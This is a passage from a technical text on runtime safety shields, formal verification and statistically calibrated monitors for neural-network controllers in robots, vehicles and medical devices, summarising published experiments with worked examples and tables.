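These three classes cover all whole numbers. In the finite game, the environment chooses a class and the system chooses one of the combinations marked "yes". The game needs one bit of memory, which records whether the current y must be above 1. If the bit is set and the environment chooses x = 2, the system must satisfy both Q and R, which is impossible, so the solver removes the position where the bit is set. The environment can always set the bit by choosing x ≤ 1, so the solver also removes the position where the bit is not set,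 and no shield exists.

Over the real numbers, the classes are x ≤ 1, 1 < x < 2 and x ≥ 2. The system can make both Q and R true for every x ≥ 2, so both positions remain.

If the specification is realizable, the last step is to turn combinations back into numbers at runtime. The shield determines the class of the current input and checks whether the controller's y gives a permitted combination. If not, it uses a solver to find a y that does. Such a y always exists, because the table contains only combinations the system can achieve.

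The method requires a solver that can decide every formula of the form "there is an x such that for all y ...". Such solvers exist for linear arithmetic over the whole numbers and for polynomials over the reals. Building the table can still take very long, because the brute-force version checks every set of true/false combinations that might describe a class. Three conditions have 8 combinations, which gives 256 sets, and five conditions give more than 4 billion. Rodríguez and Sánchez also give a faster way to search these sets.

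### Choosing the replacement

The shield should usually change the controller's command as little as possible, as a barrier-function filter does. For example, under the repaired whole-number rules, if x was 1 in the last turn and is 5 now, y must be between 2 and 5. If the controller proposes 7, the shield would change it to 5, the closest permitted value.

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) treats closeness to the proposed value as a soft constraint, which the solver satisfies only if it can. The safety rules remain hard constraints, so the replacement always obeys them. The paper shows that a closest value exists for whole numbers and states that this also holds in other domains. For real numbers, there may be no closest value. If the proposed value is 7 but y must be below 5, then 4.9, 4.99 and 4.999 are successively closer to 7, and the sequence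 can continue forever. A designer can avoid this by requiring y to be at most 4.9.

A shield may also correct harmless proposals. The simplest shield follows one winning strategy and rejects any proposal that doesn't fit it. If the strategy for x = 5 is to choose a y above 1 and at most x, the shield rejects y = 0 even when the rules allow it. A shield based on the whole winning region would accept 0, but it takes longer to compute.

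Simplifying the table can have a similar effect. Under the repaired rules, x = 0 leaves the system more options than x = 1, since y = 1 is above 0 but not above 1. Playing 0 instead of 1 never helps the environment win, so a faster version of the method treats 0 as if it were 1. This does not affect realizability, but when x is 0, the shield now rejects y = 1 even though that value breaks no rule.

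In tests with 13 specifications, the method by Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues took 0.157 ms on average to produce a value, and 0.171 ms to produce the value closest to the proposed one. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues took 0.557 ms.

Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez avoid calling a solver at runtime by computing formulas for y in advance. In the repaired example, the formula can be y = 2. This cut the time to produce a value from 169 to 2.9 microseconds. The total time hardly changed, though, because determining the class of the input took 28 ms with either version. They say this classification step is easy to speed up.

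The formulas also make the shield predictable, because a formula always gives the same result for the same inputs. When the solver was given the same inputs repeatedly, it gave a different answer than usual in 20 of 400 cases. Preparation took 0.09 seconds for the smallest specification and more than two and a half hours for one with 19 variables and 36 conditions.

### Rules that refer to earlier values

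In the example, only a yes-or-no fact passes from one turn to the next. If the rule were "the next y must be greater than the current x", the shield would have to store the number x, and no finite set of positions would be enough.

Rules that relate numbers across time can also describe counters, such as "x equals its previous value plus one". Two counters that go up and down can encode a two-counter machine, so no algorithm can determine realizability for all such specifications.

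Robots need such rules because their next position depends on the present one. Kim and colleagues consider a robot that moves along a line and must not return to a region within a set number of steps. If x is its position and a its movement, the natural way to describe its motion is "x equals the previous x plus the previous a". They replace this with one rule for each region r: "if x + a is in r, then the next x is in r". The shield can calculate x + a before the robot moves, and it only has to remember which regions the robot has visited recently. With finitely many regions and a fixed number of steps, this takes finite memory.

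The anticipation fragment is the set of specifications that allow this rewriting. The next value of each such variable must follow from the present values, and the specification may compare the variable only with constants. For example, it may include x < 10 but not x < z, where z is another variable.

The rewritten rules specify only the region of the next position, not the exact point. Suppose a cart can move one unit per step and has to alternate between position 0 and the region of positive positions. The real cart can go to 1 and back. Under the rewritten rules, the environment may place it at 5 after the first step, and it cannot get back to 0 in time. The check would therefore wrongly report that no shield exists.

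The opposite error cannot occur, because the rewritten rules allow everything the real robot can do, so a shield that wins under them also works for the robot. Kim and colleagues conclude that realizability is decidable for the anticipation fragment, but this can be true only of the rewritten specifications, because the fragment's conditions allow counters that go up and down and are compared only with zero. For specifications with such counters, realizability is undecidable in the original form.

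### A robot among obstacles

Kim and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated robot that has to reach a target among obstacles without a map. A neural network receives 23 distance readings from a laser scanner and the positions of the robot and the target, then chooses how far to turn and drive. During training without a shield, the network reached the target in 98.1 percent of runs and collided in 1.2 percent.

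The shield has one set of rules to prevent collisions and another to prevent endless back-and-forth movement. Under the collision rules, the robot may not turn left or right if any reading is at or below the threshold calculated for that direction, and it may not drive as far as the nearest obstacle in its path. Under the loop rules, it may not repeat an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. The shield sorts places and actions into grid cells to apply the loop rules.

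The loop rules can forbid all of the robot's remaining actions. With only 3 action cells and a memory of 100 steps, the shield found no permitted action at some point in 336 of 500 test runs. With 30 action cells and the same memory, this never happened, but the realizability check showed that it still could. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the check may be too cautious, because it includes situations the robot may never reach.

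They then used a shield that had passed the check to guard five controllers. Two were fully trained, two were only partly trained, and the fifth was a trained network without access to the laser readings. (The shield still received them.) Each entry gives the percentage of successful runs, then the percentage with a collision, over 500 runs:

| Controller | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with closest action |
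| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Expert B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Partly trained A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Partly trained B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| No laser readings | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

The experts did worse in these tests than in training (98.1 percent), so the "No shield" column is the fair baseline. The collision rules eliminated collisions with almost no drop in success. The controller without laser readings benefited most, but under the collision rules alone it ran out of time in 60 percent of runs, often while moving back and forth. The loop rules and the choice of the closest action helped it reach the target more often. For the other four controllers, the complete shield raised success by only 2 to 5 percentage points, about as much as success varied between groups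 of 100 runs.

Training alone was less safe. Kim and colleagues also trained networks with a method that limits collisions during learning, and the best still collided in 5 to 9 percent of runs.

Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining 1 percent of collisions to the robot's limited view and say that more laser beams would prevent them. The beams are about 15 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of 26 cm at a distance of 1 m, so the robot can miss a narrow obstacle, which the guarantee then doesn't cover.

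The rules also assume that the shield can predict the robot's next position exactly and that obstacles do not move during a step. The simulated robot needs no braking distance, so the shield only has to look one step ahead. For a car, the designer would have to include the stopping distance in the rules.

Kim and colleagues do not report how long each step takes, and they describe computing time as an open problem. Their shield gives an optimiser a limited time to find the closest permitted action. If the optimiser fails, a solver looks for any permitted action, but the published algorithm sets no time limit for this second search. A fail-safe version would need a limit and an action to take when time runs out. This robot could stand still, which might break a loop rule but would not cause a collision with a stationary obstacle.

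### Comparison with a grid

A designer can also divide continuous states and actions into cells and build an ordinary finite shield. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues point out that designers must do this by hand for shields based on plain temporal logic. Ten levels for each of the robot's 23 distance readings would give 10²³ cells. Boolean abstraction avoids this because the number of classes depends on the conditions in the specification. The whole-number example needs three classes, although x has no upper or lower limit.

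A grid also makes the shield stricter, because each decision has to be safe everywhere in a cell. Rounding can even make a shield impossible. In the real-valued example, allowing only whole numbers for y would rule out 1.5 and make the specification unrealizable.

A grid has the advantage of tracking roughly where the system is, so a solver can follow a car from cell to cell and compute when it has to brake. Boolean abstraction gives the solver only yes-or-no facts, so the designer has to supply the braking rule, for example by deriving it from a barrier function. A designer can also combine the two methods, as in the robot's loop rules, which use a grid only for the history.

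### Finding out why no shield exists

If the realizability check fails, the designer needs to know why. A synthesis tool can produce the environment's winning strategy, but this is often too large to understand. The 2025 method by Rodríguez and colleagues instead searches for a short series of inputs that defeats every possible response.

The method writes out the rules for a fixed number of steps and uses a solver to look for inputs for which every choice of outputs breaks a rule. In the whole-number example, no such input exists for one step, because the rule about the next y does not apply yet. For two steps, the solver returns x = 1 and then x = 2. The designer can see that the two rules leave no whole number for y, and can change "below x" to "at most x". The inputs 0 and 2 would also reveal the conflict, but the designer can have the solver find the inputs with the smallest jump, which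 may be more realistic.

Sometimes the environment can win only by reacting to the system. A simplified version of another example from the paper has three rules for whole numbers:

- If x is from 5 to 9, the next y must be above 9 if the present y is negative, and at most 9 otherwise.
- If x is from 10 to 15, y must be below x.
- If x is above 15, y must be above x.

The environment plays 7 and waits for y. If y is negative, it plays 10, and the next y would have to be above 9 and below 10. Otherwise it plays 18, and the next y would have to be at most 9 and above 18. No second input works in both cases, so the explanation has to include the condition on y. (The paper prints this condition as y < 5 instead of y < 0. With that version, the system could play 3 and then 9 without breaking a rule.)

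Any explanation the method finds proves that no shield exists, but failing to find a fixed series of inputs does not prove that a shield exists, because the environment may still be able to win by reacting. Explanations that include reactions take far longer to find. On 16 test specifications, the faster version of the method needed 3 to 7 seconds of preparation and then 8 to 14 seconds to search for fixed series of up to 100 inputs. With reactions, a search of up to 10 steps took 6 to 90 minutes, and a search of up to 20 steps gave no result for half of the specifications.

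Rodríguez and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated drone that has to avoid danger zones in wind. The drone can move up to 0.5 units per step in each direction, and the wind can push it up to 0.6. In one explanation, the wind was too strong for the drone to resist. In another, the drone recovered from a first gust, but a stronger one from the opposite direction pushed it into an obstacle. From the second explanation, the designers learned that their specification let the wind reverse from one step to the next, which they considered unrealistic.

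The designers can repair the specification by assuming limits on the wind's strength and how quickly it may change. For example, if the wind can push the drone by at most 0.4 units per step, the drone can hold its position. The monitor then has to check during flight that the wind stays within this limit.

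## Guarding a neural network controller

The shield that Kim and colleagues built for their robot checks each command without any knowledge of how the neural network produced it. A designer can also examine the network before deployment and try to prove that it never gives an unsafe command, either instead of using a shield or in addition to it.

A guard keeps forbidden commands from taking effect as long as its sensors, model and fallback work as assumed. As with Simplex, retraining the network does not affect this guarantee. But a guard doesn't improve the network, and if the network often proposes unsafe commands, the fallback will control the system much of the time.

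An advance proof covers every command the network can give within a stated range of inputs, so the system needs no command checks there. However, the proof applies to only one set of weights, so the designer has to repeat it after each retraining. If the designer uses both methods, the guard can protect the system until the new proof is finished, and afterwards in any region where the proof failed.

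### Checking the network against a proven envelope

ModelPlex tests each command during operation against a control envelope, a proven rule that lets the controller choose among several safe commands. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, run this test in advance for all inputs at once. Their method, VerSAILLE, searches for a state that satisfies the envelope's invariant but in which the network's command breaks the rule. If no such state exists, the network can never take the system outside the invariant, so the modelled system stays safe indefinitely.

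Suppose the envelope for the car with 5 m/s² brakes and the invariant d ≥ v²/10 permits any acceleration that leaves the invariant true a tenth of a second later. A very small network computes the acceleration as d/10 − v/4, limited to the range from −5 to 2 m/s². At 20 m/s with a gap of 41 m, the invariant holds because the car needs 40 m to stop. But the network brakes at just 0.9 m/s², so a tenth of a second later the gap is 39.0 m and the car needs 39.6 m to stop. The search would find a state like this one, and the designer would have to retrain the network or guard it.

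The search is difficult for a real network, because v² is not linear and fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions. These verifiers mostly handle networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For all inputs that switch on the same neurons, such a network is a linear formula.

Teuber and colleagues use this in a second algorithm, Mosaic. It encloses each curve between straight lines and gives the resulting linear questions to an existing verifier. A counterexample may result from this approximation, so Mosaic takes the surrounding region in which the same neurons are on, replaces the network with its linear formula for that region, and has a solver test the exact condition. The solver then handles only the network's few inputs instead of all its neurons.

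They applied the method to networks with 270 neurons that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below, 6 to 40 seconds before a near-collision. It checked eight cases separately, one for each possible previous advisory. The networks were safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and each of these checks took about 20 minutes. They were unsafe in the other six cases. In one example, the network advised a climb and then a descent, which led to a near-collision six seconds later.

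For each unsafe case, the tool listed every region with a counterexample, which came to between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. A designer can use this list to retrain the controller or to decide where a fallback must take over. The eight checks took about 28 hours in total on a laptop processor, so repeating them after each retraining is possible but slow.

The guarantee has no time limit, but it covers only the stated input ranges for height, speed and time. A partial analysis of climbing and descending intruders found counterexamples even in the two safe cases. The analysis also left out the advisory "clear of conflict". Network size is another limit. As of 2024, the largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified had 270 neurons, far fewer than a network that drives a car from camera images.

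The third test case shows why a designer might still want such a proof. A network that steered a simulated Zeppelin through wind performed very well on average, but verification showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

VerSAILLE also needs a verified envelope to start from. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, instead builds its invariant proof from first principles, using differential equations for how the body processes and responds to the drug.

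### Neural Simplex: retraining after an intervention

In a traditional Simplex system, the untrusted controller learns nothing from an intervention and may repeat its mistake as soon as it regains control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, add retraining. While the fallback is in charge, the network keeps receiving the current state and proposing commands, which have no effect on the real system. At each step:

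1. A simulator computes where the network's proposal would have led.
2. If the monitor would have blocked the proposal, the proposal receives a large negative reward. Otherwise its reward depends on how well it performs the task.
3. The learning algorithm updates the network.

The fallback's own commands never serve as training examples, because the network would learn to imitate the fallback and might lose performance.

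Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that has to reach a target among twelve obstacles. The fallback controller brakes, turns the rover to a safe heading and drives on slowly enough to remain safe. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 m to stop, and the monitor adds a margin of 0.21 m. It switches to the fallback when the network's next command would bring a rover at top speed closer than 0.41 m to an obstacle. It returns control to the network only when the distance reaches 0.81 m, which gives the network at least four steps before the monitor can intervene again.

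(For the general case, the paper proposes returning control when the system is far enough from the states that trigger the fallback. The published formula uses the largest distance to any such state, which would almost always be far enough. It should use the smallest.)

In 10,000 runs, the monitor intervened in 456, and the fallback was in charge for about 71,000 steps. To measure what the network had learned, the researchers ran each version without its guard from the same 1,000 starting points and ended a run at the first command that the monitor would have blocked:

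| Result of the run | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command the monitor would have blocked | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Time ran out | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than another three million steps of the original training. However, the obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the table shows improvement on only one course. Even there, the retrained network would still have given an unsafe command in 8 of 1,000 runs, so the rover still needs the guard.

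The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. An overdose can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and the controller cannot take insulin back. The fallback can only switch off the pump, so the monitor must intervene while that can still keep blood sugar from falling too low. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. The monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs, and after that it never intervened in 10,000 runs.

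Without the guard, the original network gave an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs, while the retrained network never gave one. The retrained network's average reward was 2.9 times as high, mostly because its runs lasted 2.3 times as long. The guard protects only against low blood sugar. Switching off the pump does nothing to prevent blood sugar from becoming too high.

### Interval observers for a state the sensors do not show

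The rover's monitor gets the rover's speed and its distance to obstacles directly. Many systems have quantities that no sensor measures directly, and the network receives noisy readings of the rest. An interval observer calculates a lower and an upper bound for each part of the true state. At each step, it predicts the next bounds with a model of the system that includes the network, then corrects them with the new measurements.

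The observer therefore needs bounds on the network's output when the input can lie anywhere in a range. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) derives two auxiliary networks from the original, one for each bound. The first computes a lower bound on each neuron's value by multiplying positive weights by the lower bounds of the inputs and negative weights by the upper bounds. The second swaps the input bounds to compute an upper bound.

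This is fast, but it treats the neurons as if they varied independently. Suppose one neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, x − 1), and the network outputs the first minus the second. If x is between 1 and 3, the output is always 1. But the first neuron ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2, so the auxiliary networks give an output range from −1 to 3.

Wide output ranges from the network can make the observer useless, because they widen the state's interval at the next step. Suppose the correction halves the interval's width at each step, while noise and disturbances add 0.2. If the network's output range adds a tenth of the old width, the interval settles at a width of 0.5. If it adds three tenths, the width settles at 1.0. If it adds half, the width grows by 0.2 at every step, and the bounds, though still correct, soon become too wide to be useful. Xiang therefore gives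 a second set of conditions under which the interval stays bounded.

*Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) accounts for measurement noise and disturbances, which Xiang's method does not cover. It also calculates the exact output range of a ReLU network. An optimiser treats each neuron as an on/off switch and searches for the combinations that give the lowest and highest outputs. In the example above, it would find that the output is exactly 1.

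In a simulation, a network with 30 hidden neurons controlled a car that was following another. The optimisation took 0.006 s per step on average, and the car received a command every 0.1 s. Thirty switches, one per neuron, have about a billion combinations. The optimiser can usually rule out most of them, but the average doesn't show how long the slowest step takes, and a larger network has many more combinations.

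The monitor's verdict is "safe" if the whole interval lies within the safe set and "undefined" otherwise. An "undefined" verdict means that either the state is unsafe or the bounds are too wide. A fail-safe monitor must treat "undefined" as a refusal and compare the interval with the trigger set instead of the safe set.

The same intervals can reveal faults. When Lan and colleagues added a small error to the car's acceleration command, the command left the exact range but stayed inside the wider range from the auxiliary networks, so the wider range did not reveal the fault. They also falsified the position or speed that the car ahead reported by radio. This hardly changed the network's output, so even the exact range did not reveal the fault. The monitor detected it only by comparing the reported gap with the predicted interval.

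### Checking a learned certificate around the current state

A trained neural network used as a barrier function is a learned certificate. It doesn't prove anything until it has been verified, and verifying it over the whole state space can take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) verifies the certificate while the system runs, and only for states the system could soon reach.

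Let B be the certificate. Like any barrier function, B must be negative in every unsafe state, and wherever B is at least zero, it may fall only at a limited rate and may not fall at all where B = 0. B must also be at least zero in every initial state.

The monitor does not look inside the controller and knows only the limits on its commands. At each step it does the following:

1. It calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach within the chosen horizon under any permitted commands. The set widens with time, so the paper calls it a cone.
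2. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the check ends with a positive verdict.
3. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B = 0.
4. It checks the conditions in the piece of the state space around that point where the same neurons are on. Since B is linear there, this takes only linear inequalities.
5. It moves on to neighbouring pieces, in which one neuron has switched, as far as the cone extends. If a piece fails, the monitor triggers the fallback.

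The horizon has to include the time the monitor needs. Let h be the warning time the fallback requires and ε the time between observations. The monitor checks h + 2ε ahead and must finish within ε. With h = 10 s and ε = 0.1 s, a check that starts at 5.0 s covers the period up to 15.2 s. Its result arrives by 5.1 s and remains in use until the next one arrives, at 5.2 s at the latest. If that next check fails, the fallback still has at least 10 s before the system can reach a state where the certificate is invalid.

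Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another and must stay within its line of sight. They compared it with a tool that verifies the whole certificate in advance, using 323 runs from random starting points:

| Certificate network | Verification in advance | Warnings with a 4 s horizon | Warnings with a 20 s horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 50 s | 0 | 0 |
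| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Invalid, after 6 s | 5 | 181 |

(For the network with 8 layers, the published counts cover only 306 of the 323 runs at the longest horizon.)

The monitor took less than 16 ms per step on average, and the satellite received a command every 100 ms. It found errors in the certificate that the advance verification could not settle in two hours. But a warning means only that the certificate fails somewhere in the cone, at a point the satellite might never have reached. With the largest network, a fallback would have interrupted more than half of the runs at a horizon of 20 s and fewer than 2 percent at 4 s, but the shorter horizon leaves less time to react.

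The proof requires every check to finish in time. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks can take longer near the edge of the certified region, where the cone may cross many pieces. The fallback also has the least time to act there.

The limit on how fast B may fall is also hard to check, because whether B falls at the boundary depends on the controller's command there, which a monitor of a black box cannot know in advance. To be conclusive on its own, the check must succeed for every permitted thrust. If it shows only that some thrust would work, the system also needs a filter that makes the controller use that thrust. The paper does not specify whether its checker covers every permitted thrust or only finds one that works.

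Henzinger and colleagues also describe verification-guided shielding, a method by Corsi and colleagues that combines advance proofs with a guard. An analysis before deployment identifies the regions where the network needs the guard.

### Repairing the network and its certificate

The states that trigger a warning can also serve as training data. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) run a monitor on many simulated runs to record states where the system is unsafe or the certificate breaks one of its conditions. They then retrain the controller and the certificate together by minimising an error with one term for each condition. Each term is zero if the certificate meets that condition at all recorded states.

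The method needs a simulator of the system but not its equations. The first version of the monitor estimates how fast B is changing by dividing the change in B between consecutive observations by the time between them. The second version also estimates how soon the system could become unsafe or violate a certificate condition, assuming the strongest possible acceleration in the worst direction. According to the text, it warns when this time is below a threshold, but the formal definition has the comparison backwards. The monitor finds the shortest time with an approximate search, so the warning comes too late if the search misses the fastest route to danger.

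Yu and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others. They measured the share of time it spent in safe states:

| Controller | Time in safe states | Time when B met the condition on its rate of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Retrained only on unsafe states | 96.61% | Not applicable |
| Repaired with the first monitor | 99.13% | 90.66% |
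| Repaired with the second monitor, best settings | 99.09% | 91.67% |

In a two-minute flight, the repair reduced the time in unsafe states from about seven seconds to one. Monitoring the certificate helped because it also flagged safe states that were about to lead to danger. The repaired certificate still violated the condition on its rate of change about 9 percent of the time, so it does not prove the drone safe. Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for the repaired controller, and they recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90 percent of the time.

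Two of these researchers later developed the 2025 runtime check, which examines whole regions instead of single observed states. It could supply counterexamples to the same retraining loop, but Henzinger and colleagues left that for future work.

### Why an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous

Some monitors check for signs that the network is in a situation its training did not cover. One kind compares the input with the training data, for example by measuring its distance from the nearest training example. Another kind records which combinations of neurons were on during training, or the range of each neuron's output, and raises an alarm when a new combination occurs or an output falls outside its range.

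Such a monitor detects novelty, which may or may not coincide with danger. Suppose a car's network has one neuron that is on above 10 m/s and another that is on when the gap is below 30 m. During training, the two were never on together. With brakes that deliver 8 m/s², three situations give these results:

| Speed and gap | Neurons on | Novelty monitor | Distance needed to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
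| 11 m/s, 29 m | Both | Alarm | 7.6 m, so the car is safe |
| 30 m/s, 40 m | Only the first | No alarm | 56.3 m, so the car cannot stop in time |
| 25 m/s, 28 m | Both | Alarm | 39.1 m, so the car cannot stop in time |

The alarm is right only in the last case. In the second case, the combination of neurons is familiar even though the car is about to crash.

The experiments above illustrate both errors. Teuber and colleagues found thousands of unsafe regions within the ordinary input ranges of the collision-avoidance networks, and a monitor that only flagged inputs outside those ranges would have missed all of them. Phan and colleagues report that their rover coped well, though not perfectly, with obstacle fields it had never encountered, so a novelty alarm would often have stopped it unnecessarily.

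Detection and false-alarm rates need careful reading for this reason. A detection rate depends on which unfamiliar inputs the testers chose, since a night scene is easier to tell from daylight than thick fog is from thin fog. It also counts unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the network would have handled them correctly. Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high for a controller. A monitor that flags 1 percent of normal inputs, at ten inputs a second, raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. (Statistical calibration can set this rate, but it cannot turn a measure of novelty into a measure of danger.)

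Novelty monitors are more useful when the guard depends on a learned component. If a network estimates the gap from camera images, the stopping-distance condition is only as accurate as that estimate. The guard cannot detect the error by arithmetic, but an image unlike anything in the training data is a reason to trust the estimate less. Lan and colleagues mention a system by Cofer and colleagues (2020) for a network that taxis aircraft, in which one monitor measures the aircraft's position relative to the runway and another measures how far the network deviates from its training data.

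### Training with the guard on or off

A network that learns by trial and error on a real machine needs a guard from the start, because some of its trials would cause damage. But the guard also changes what the network learns. Suppose a car's network always proposes full acceleration, and the guard brakes whenever necessary. If the reward depends only on what the car does, the network receives the same reward as one that brakes by itself, so it comes to rely on the guard instead of learning to brake.

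Phan and colleagues tested this with a simulated pendulum that a controller has to balance upright. They compared three ways of handling a command that the guard would block:

- The guard substitutes the fallback's command, and the network learns from that command as if it were its own.
- The guard substitutes a random safe command, and the network learns from that.
- The network learns from its own blocked command, with a penalty, and the fallback ends the run safely.

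After a million training steps, they ran each network from 1,000 starting points without replacing its commands, and ended a run at the first unsafe command or after 500 steps. They did this with two learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG:

| What the network learned from | Runs with an unsafe command | Average steps, TRPO | Average steps, DDPG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fallback's command | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15 | 15 |
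| A random safe command | 1,000 of 1,000 | 2 | 14 |
| Its own command, with a penalty | 0 of 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The networks in the first two rows were never trained on examples of unsafe commands and their consequences, so they had not learned to avoid such commands. With the guard on, the pendulum would still have been safe, but the guard would have had to intervene almost immediately.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, though, because the training runs continued after an intervention in the first two cases and ended in the third. A pendulum is also a simple system, and the result may not hold for every learning algorithm.

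The rover and the artificial pancreas show that a network can learn well while a guard protects the system. Their networks were also penalized for unsafe proposals, even though the fallback was in control. A designer who trains a network under a guard should therefore record both the proposed command and the one that took effect, and penalize the network for unsafe proposals.

If the network can learn in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, the guard can stay off until deployment. Kim and colleagues trained their robot this way, and the shield they added afterwards still eliminated the expert controllers' collisions. Yu and colleagues used the drone's unsafe states as training data, which they could not have collected with a perfect guard on.

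But a network that has never trained with a guard may not have learned how to proceed after an intervention. It can propose the same blocked command repeatedly, or make the system move back and forth, as Kim and colleagues' controller without laser readings often did.

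## Setting the error rate when the monitor must estimate

A monitor will sometimes be wrong when it estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images or judges whether an e-mail contains personal data. Interval observers give reliable bounds only when every sensor error has a known limit, and Ray's theorem on gates assumes that outside judgements are correct. Where neither condition holds, the designer has to set a maximum error rate and show that the monitor stays within it.

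### Misses and false alarms

The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor allows. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. A complete detector has a miss rate of zero, and an accurate one has a false-alarm rate of zero.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The monitor allows 1 of the 20 dangerous actions and blocks 499 of the 9,980 harmless ones, so its error rate is 5 percent for each group. Yet 96 percent of the blocked actions are harmless, because harmless actions are far more common.

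Most monitors that must estimate danger compute a score and block every action whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, until the monitor blocks every action. Ray applies a classical result of Neyman and Pearson to a single decision of this kind. For each miss rate, there is a lowest false-alarm rate that any rule or combination of judges can achieve with the same information. To reduce both kinds of error, a designer must give the monitor better information or, if the monitor falls short of this limit, make better use of the information it has.

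### Conformal calibration

A fail-safe design fixes the miss rate first and accepts the false alarms that result. Conformal calibration is a statistical method for choosing the threshold. In the version Ray uses, it works as follows:

1. Collect n dangerous cases that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Compute the danger score of each.
3. Multiply n + 1 by the permitted miss rate and round down to get a whole number k.
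4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. If k is 0, block everything.

With 99 dangerous cases and a permitted miss rate of 5 percent, k is 5. A new dangerous case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the monitor misses it only if it ranks in the lowest five.

This argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from the same source are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails when the calibration cases come from summer roads and the new case comes from an icy one. It may also fail after the controller is retrained, because the new controller may get into kinds of danger that the old one never did. It fails too when someone deliberately disguises a dangerous action to get it past the monitor.

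The guarantee holds even if the score is pure noise, but the method then keeps the miss rate at 5 percent by blocking about 95 percent of harmless actions.

The 5 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 19 cases, the threshold is the lowest score. If the cases are independent and no scores tie, there is a 38 percent chance (0.95¹⁹) that the monitor's true miss rate is above 5 percent, and a 14 percent chance that it is above 10 percent. A designer who wants 95 percent confidence that this particular monitor's miss rate is at most 5 percent can use the lowest of 59 scores, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives a much higher estimate of about 600 cases for the same miss rate and confidence. It uses a general inequality that is far from tight when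 the threshold lies below every calibration score.

Misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a single driver, who will probably never have more than one collision. But a company with a large fleet might see many warnings fail on the same foggy morning, even though each warning separately has the promised miss rate.

### Monitors that learn to predict danger

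Luo and colleagues calibrated a driver warning system on two sets of recorded traffic. An existing model predicted where the surrounding cars would go. They scored each situation by the predicted distance to the nearest car, counting cars in the direction of travel as closer. Most experiments used only about 50 dangerous cases. The miss rate stayed within the limit, and in many setups the system raised false alarms in fewer than 1 percent of safe situations.

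The monitor in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) needs no prediction model. A person watches a robot and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The monitor stores the final states of the stopped runs, along with states from safe runs. During operation, it takes the distance from the current state to the nearest unsafe example and subtracts the distance to the nearest safe one, so a low result indicates danger.

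In one test, a simulated quadcopter flew towards a goal among obstacles that its controller did not know about, and it crashed in 52 percent of the demonstration flights. Collisions ended the runs automatically, so nobody had to label them. The researchers used 25 crashes and a permitted miss rate of 20 percent. With the warning system, the quadcopter had no collisions in 50 new flights. They also tried a version that measured only the distance to the nearest safe state. It raised many false alarms, as novelty monitors do, because new flights often started far from any recorded flight.

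The permitted miss rate applies to a whole flight, although the monitor checks every state. A flight ends at its first unsafe state, so the proof only requires the monitor to recognise that state, without requiring an earlier alert. Even an alert at the moment of the crash therefore counts as a success. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking a state several steps before the failure instead. For a fail-safe monitor, the marked state must be one from which the fallback can still recover.

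Other monitors predict whether a temporal-logic formula will hold. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) describes predictive runtime verification, in which the monitor predicts possible continuations of the run so it can reach a verdict sooner.

### The price of rare misses

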